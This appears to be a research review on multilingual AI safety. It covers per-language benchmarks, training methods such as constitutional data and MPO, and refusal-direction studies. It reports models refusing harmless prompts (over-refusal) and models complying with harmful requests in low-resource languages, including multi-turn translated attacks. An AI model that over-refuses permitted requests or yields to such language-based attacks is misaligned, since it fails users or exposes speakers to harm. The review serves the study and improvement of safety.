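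With harmful prompts alone, a tester cannot distinguish a careful model from one that refuses everything, since both would score 100% in every language. Testers also need harmless prompts, to measure over-refusal. Mustafa and Wu found that only 5 of the 27 safety benchmarks measure this systematically. The two kinds of error can vary separately. In tests by Al Sahili and colleagues, the small model Llama-3.1-8B refused too few harmful requests outside English, while Qwen2.5-7B refused too many harmless ones in all 11 other languages.

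Yong and colleagues suggest that models should meet a basic threshold in every language, and that researchers should explore further thresholds suited to each language's culture and users. They don't say how to set these thresholds. Without a firm minimum, a lower threshold for a difficult language could be used to justify giving its speakers less protection.

### Reporting the results

Results for each language are more useful than any single summary, because readers can use them to calculate the average and lowest score for the languages they care about. Mustafa and Wu want benchmarks to report these results by default. The Frontier Model Forum recommends breaking results down further by dialect or script, type of harm, method of testing and disagreement between raters.

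*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) shows how averaging safety scores across languages can hide differences between them. It tested 14 models with 2,680 prompts, divided equally between English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, and scored a refusal as 1, a partial or evasive answer as 0.5 and full compliance as 0. Its comparison table lists each model's English score and its average over all four languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 on average, a difference of 0.12. But because that average includes English, it understates the gap. The average for the other three languages is about 0.49, which is about 0.16 below the English score. The table also doesn't show whether the model scored lower in all three languages or mainly in one.

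In the same test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 in every language because the companies' moderation systems blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The scores therefore measure the safety of the products rather than of the models themselves. The Frontier Model Forum advises testing the model and the filters around it separately, so that a developer can tell which has failed.

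Of the other 12 models, seven scored lower over all four languages than in English, two scored the same and three scored slightly higher. The differences were mostly small, but Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese have large amounts of training data, so the test gives little information about low-resource languages.

Developers' own reports, often called system cards, vary in how much information they give about languages. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported that it ran its tests of single answers only in English. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company tested that model's harmlessness in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian and found minimal differences. These seven languages do not include Bengali and Swahili, which had the highest rates of unsafe answers in *A Translational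 Note on AI Safety Evaluation*. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic warns that "output quality varies by language", but this general warning does not show whether the safeguards work in a particular language, such as Swahili.

Yong and colleagues want a disclaimer where a model has had no safety training in a language, so that speakers know the risk and communities can decide whether to use the model. The statement in the Opus 4.1 card comes close, because it follows Bender's rule by naming English. But it describes the tests, not the safety training, and a model can have had safety training in a language in which nobody tested it.

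A useful disclaimer would cover both and appear inside the product in the language concerned, because few Tagalog speakers will look for a warning in a long English technical document. A public list of unprotected languages could also help people who want to misuse a model, a risk the survey does not discuss. That is a reason to fix the gaps quickly, but a weak reason to keep users uninformed, because anyone can look for the gaps by trying prompts in other languages.

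The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 partly address the problem. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they include an acknowledgement that models should work better in more languages and that developers need tests for languages and cultures that existing evaluations neglect. The survey's recommendations are more concrete, because outsiders can check whether a developer has published its lowest score and named the languages without safety training.

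## How to make safety training work beyond English

Yong and colleagues suggest creating training data about the harms that matter in each culture. They also suggest studying why safety training in one language does or doesn't change a model's behavior in another. They tested neither idea, but later work is relevant to both.

### Training data from written principles

Safety data is expensive to collect by hand, so developers working in English often have a model generate it. Yong and colleagues propose extending one such method, constitutional AI, to other cultures. Its "constitution" is a list of written principles, and the method would work as follows:

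1. People who know the culture write principles that describe its harms.
2. A model drafts a text, which may be harmful.
3. The model criticizes the draft against the principles and revises it, if necessary several times.
4. The draft and the revision form a preference pair, with the revision marked as better.
5. Developers train a model on many such pairs, so that it comes to favor texts like the revisions.

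The insult "banana" means that a person is yellow on the outside and white on the inside. Safety training could include the principle that the word is an insult when it refers to a person of Asian descent. If the model drafts a joke that calls a classmate with Western tastes "such a banana", it can use this principle to recognize the insult and rewrite the joke, while a general rule against racial slurs might not be enough. A literal translation of the joke into a language without this insult would just compare the classmate to a fruit, so a model trained on it would learn nothing about the harm.

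Principles also have to allow harmless speech. The survey mentions a Chinese word that literally means "dick" but that people can also use to praise someone for a remarkable talent. If a constitution listed the word as obscene without mentioning this second use, the model might learn to refuse compliments that contain it.

The method needs local experts to write the principles, a model that is competent in the language, and native speakers to check both the principles and the resulting data. If the experts leave out a harm, nothing prompts the model to check for it. A weak model may misapply a principle or write a clumsy revision, and training on that pair then reinforces the wrong behavior. Without native speakers' checks, such mistakes go straight into training. A competent model is the hardest of the three to get, because models write worst in the languages with the least safety data.

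The *BABELSAFE* benchmark also builds on written rules, but they come from regulations, which may omit an insult like "banana".

### Translating English data and then revising it

Yong and colleagues also suggest starting from machine translation. A model would then critique and revise the translated text, looking for harms lost in translation and for biases the translation added, such as gender stereotypes. This reuses existing data and draws on decades of research into adapting texts between cultures. In the "banana" joke, the revision could replace the fruit with a comparable local insult. But this method misses harms that were never in the English data, so generating texts from local principles should cover more local harms.

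Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, combined translation with local detail. They had a model turn harmful English prompts into templates with blanks, translate the templates, and fill the blanks in the target language. Some versions mention local groups, events or institutions. Others fill the same blanks with harmless words, to train models not to refuse harmless requests. This produced about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English prompts.

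Models wrote and checked the lists of local references, so the method mostly does without the local experts that Yong and colleagues consider necessary. In a small study, safety experts who spoke 11 of the languages rated the prompts 4.46 out of 5 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. The 65% is a concern because a model trained on harmful prompts labelled harmless could learn to answer them.

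### What existing datasets contain

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, published in August 2026, audited 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French. Despite the title, many are tests or collections of labelled posts. The audit checked for six kinds of harm: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. Material originally written in the language covered four of the six in both French and Swahili, but only two in Hausa. Swahili, unlike French, had native misinformation data, which was collected around an election.

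Neither African language had any native material on self-harm or sexual content, and Hausa had no translated self-harm data either. This is a serious gap because people often discuss these subjects in euphemisms that a translation from English would miss.

The audit also found that one project got very different results from the same translation process. The project translated policy documents and conversations into Swahili and Hausa and set a minimum quality score of 70. The Swahili documents scored 93.30 and the Hausa conversations 93.31. The Hausa documents scored only 66.37, but the project released them anyway.

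Dataset sizes can be misleading too. Four Swahili datasets draw on the same pool of tweets, so adding up their sizes counts many tweets more than once. One Hausa test has 986 prompts according to its paper, but the released version has only 300.

Most of the datasets contain single prompts or posts, but longer conversations may now be the bigger problem. In a 2026 study cited in the audit, commercial models mostly resisted single harmful requests translated into low-resource languages. Over several turns, however, they gave harmful answers in roughly 42 to 71% of cases, depending on the model and language. The only multi-turn data the audit found for Hausa and Swahili was synthetic and machine-translated. More native-language conversations might help, but the audit did not test this.

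### A trial in Taiwanese Mandarin

*Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (March 2026) tests locally grounded data with Breeze Guard, a filter that labels users' prompts as harmful or harmless. Experts wrote example prompts for six kinds of harm common in Taiwan, along with harmless prompts that look similar. The team then used Gemini 3 Pro to generate more than 12,000 variations, choosing it partly because several other models refused to write harmful text. Another model filtered the results, and people reviewed a large part of them.

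The team compared Breeze Guard with IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, a general-purpose filter of the same size, on 400 Taiwanese prompts and two English tests. Breeze Guard can label a prompt directly or reason first. The F1 scores below combine the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Test | Granite Guardian | Breeze Guard, direct | Breeze Guard, with reasoning |
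|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese prompts, overall | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Scams | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Unlawful financial advice | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Political manipulation | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| ToxicChat (English) | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| AegisSafetyTest (English) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The gains were largest for scams, such as fake messages telling people to cancel an instalment plan at a cash machine. Granite Guardian did as well or better on political manipulation, although those prompts contain local insults. Perhaps this is because an unfamiliar insult still sounds hostile, while a scam imitates an ordinary message from a shop.

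It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new data. The two filters have different base models, and Breeze Guard's had already learned from a large collection of Taiwanese text. Before any safety fine-tuning, this base model recognized "you're so Hakka" as a stereotype about stinginess, whereas Granite's treated it as neutral. The team believes fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to apply cultural knowledge it already has. The team also chose the harm categories for both the training data and the test. Training Granite on the same 12,000 prompts would have better isolated the effect of the data.

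### Why refusal training carries over poorly

No one can produce data like this for every language, so developers also depend on cross-lingual transfer, where behavior learned in one language carries over to another. Yong and colleagues note that in earlier studies, training against toxicity and bias transferred well between languages, but training to refuse harmful requests did not. One possible reason is that reducing toxicity mainly changes which words a model tends to write, while refusing a harmful request requires the model to first recognize the harm.

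Some newer models reliably refuse harmful prompts in many languages. Neuwinger and colleagues tested open models on harmful prompts translated into dozens of languages. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers only 0.4% of the time, though GPT-OSS-20B also refused 32% of the harmless prompts. Olmo-3.1-32B gave unsafe answers to none of the English originals but to 13.7% of the translated prompts. Llama-3.3-70B did worse in English, with unsafe answers to 13.0% of the originals and 5.3% of the translations.

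The team then trained several smaller models on its data. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 15.9% to 2.0%, while over-refusal rose from 4.5% to 5.3%. The model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 84.0 to 68.5. Safety improved almost as much in languages that were not in the training data as in those that were, so refusal training that covers many languages can carry over to others. The main results don't show whether the variety of languages was the reason, because they include no model trained on an equal amount of English data.

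### Using a strong language to train weaker ones

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use a model's behavior in its strongest language, usually English, as the target for other languages. They start from the reward gap, which measures how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one. For a request *x*, a safe answer *s* and an unsafe answer *u*, the reward gap is

RG = log P(*s* given *x*) / length of *s* − log P(*u* given *x*) / length of *u*

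Here P is the probability the model assigns to the answer, and length is counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Dividing by length matters because longer texts have lower probabilities, and refusals are usually short.

The team measured the gap on 100 examples in each language and compared it with the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, reward gap | Llama-3.1-8B, unsafe | Gemma-2-9B, reward gap | Gemma-2-9B, unsafe |
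|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% | 2.32 | 0% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% | 0.76 | 4% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% | 0.69 | 9% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% | 0.44 | 14% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% | 0.41 | 26% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% | 0.42 | 24% |

A gap of 1.58 means that in Llama-3.1, the safe English answer is nearly five times as probable per token as the unsafe one. In Bengali, the two are almost equally probable. But the gap is only a rough guide to safety. In a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili had a slightly larger gap than Bengali but a much higher rate of unsafe answers (98% versus 69%).

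MPO trains the model to minimize (β × RG in the weaker language − RG in English)², where β is a scaling constant. The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the original model, so the target stays fixed. If the gap in Swahili is too small, training makes the safe Swahili answer more probable and the unsafe one less probable. A second term penalizes changes to the model's internal representation of English text, to protect its abilities in English.

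Zhao and colleagues trained models on only 100 English preference pairs and their machine translations into six languages, 700 pairs in all. On MultiJail, a test of harmful prompts in several languages, Llama-3.1's average rate of unsafe answers fell from 31.9% to 6.0%. Its rate fell from 37.8% to 10.8% in Swahili and from 49.5% to 12.4% in Bengali. The best of the other training methods they tried brought the average down to 11.5%. Gemma-2 was safer to begin with and improved less, from 11.0% to 6.8%.

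General ability stayed about the same on tests of conversation, knowledge and mathematics. These tests don't include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they can't rule out over-refusal. MPO also transfers the model's English judgments, including mistaken ones, to other languages. If the model doesn't recognize "banana" as an insult in English, matching the English reward gap won't teach it to do so in Malay.

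*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method that needs no example answers from outside the model. The method trains the model only on prompts from the XSafety benchmark, so XSafety is no longer a fair test of the trained model.

### Whether languages share a representation of refusal

Inside a model, each prompt produces a long list of numbers called activations. Harmful and harmless prompts produce different activations on average, and researchers call this difference the refusal direction because it is closely tied to whether the model refuses.

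Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, compared refusal directions in 14 languages and found them roughly parallel. Strengthening the refusal signal with the English direction made models refuse more harmful requests in other languages too. This suggests that a model uses the same refusal mechanism across languages.

They attribute the remaining failures to poor recognition of harm. In English, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts form fairly distinct groups, but in other languages they overlap more. This explanation is incomplete, because by their measure Llama-3.1-8B separated the groups better in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet it complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

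In August 2026, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, disputed that safety training carries over to languages with little data. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts and also wrote versions adapted to local culture. The team then calculated how much of the English refusal signal remained:

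retained signal = 100 × (*e* · *t*) / (*e* · *e*)

Here *e* is the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless English prompts, *t* is the same difference in the other language, and the dot is the dot product, which measures how closely two directions agree. A result of 100% means the full English signal is present, and a negative result means *t* points the opposite way from *e*.

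Less than 10% of the signal remained in 11 of the 12 main combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, with about 27%. For literal translations, the signal was negative in six combinations. Literal and culturally adapted prompts gave similar results within each language, so cultural phrasing seems to matter less than the language itself. Training data about local harms may therefore do little good if the model barely connects the language with refusal.

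These findings conflict less than the two titles suggest. Wang and colleagues claim universality only for languages in which a model already refuses reliably, treat Yoruba as an exception, and warn that their results may not extend to languages with very little data. The two teams also tested different things. Wang and colleagues artificially strengthened the refusal signal and found that models responded to it in other languages. Oppong and colleagues measured whether harmful prompts produce the signal on their own, and found that in four African languages they mostly do not. Both results can hold if a model has a refusal mechanism that is shared across languages but that a harmful request in Hausa, for example, does not trigger.

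The weak signal could have other causes. The models understood Twi and Amharic poorly, and they split Amharic words into many fragments, which could distort the measurements. But Oppong and colleagues give an example in which Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in fluent Swahili, so poor understanding cannot explain every failure. Their evidence is correlational, and they recommend experiments that change the activations directly.

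*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that a model was safer in languages that shared more of its internal safety pathways with high-resource languages. In both models tested, training aimed at those pathways led to a lower average rate of unsafe answers than the other methods compared.

### What safety training costs speakers of different languages

Safety training can also make a model less useful. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this by comparing four large open models with versions of them that lack refusal behavior. Both versions answered harmless prompts that sound sensitive, in English and five other languages. The "safety cost" is the share of comparisons in which an automatic judge rated the version without refusals more helpful. Because both versions of a model are compared in the same language, weak general ability in that language should not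 be mistaken for an effect of safety training.

Safety training usually reduced helpfulness more for speakers of the other languages than for English speakers, especially in Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B. In many cases it also protected them less, a combination Yoon and colleagues call a "double penalty". On the prompts closest to the border of what is harmful, most of this loss in helpfulness came from refusals. On the others, the models often answered, but with less complete or less practical information.

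The abstract says that non-English users "consistently" bear a higher cost, but Qwen3-32B is an exception. Its cost was 57.4% in English, 55.6% in Chinese, and between 44% and 47% in Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. Yoon and colleagues attribute the lower costs to safety training having barely any effect in those languages.

They found a similar pattern when they trained two smaller models that differed only in 20,000 training examples, which were English safety data for one model and ordinary instructions for the other. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and averaged about 42% in four other languages. This fits the evidence that refusal training in English carries over poorly to other languages. A low safety cost can therefore be a bad sign, and it can be interpreted only alongside a measure of how safe the model is in that language.

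### Tracing answers back to training data

Yong and colleagues also recommend influence functions for studying cross-lingual transfer. These estimate how a model's output would change if a particular training example had more or less weight. Researchers can use them to find which training examples made an answer more likely, without retraining the model for each example.

Researchers could use influence functions to estimate whether a model's refusal in Swahili depends mainly on Swahili safety data or on English data. They could also look for documents that weaken a model's safety when developers adapt it to a new language. Yong and colleagues knew of very little work of this kind in 2025, and no study since then appears to have used influence functions on multilingual safety. Researchers who try this should check their results with another technique, because relying on one type of method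 may give an incomplete view of how data influences a model, according to *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026).
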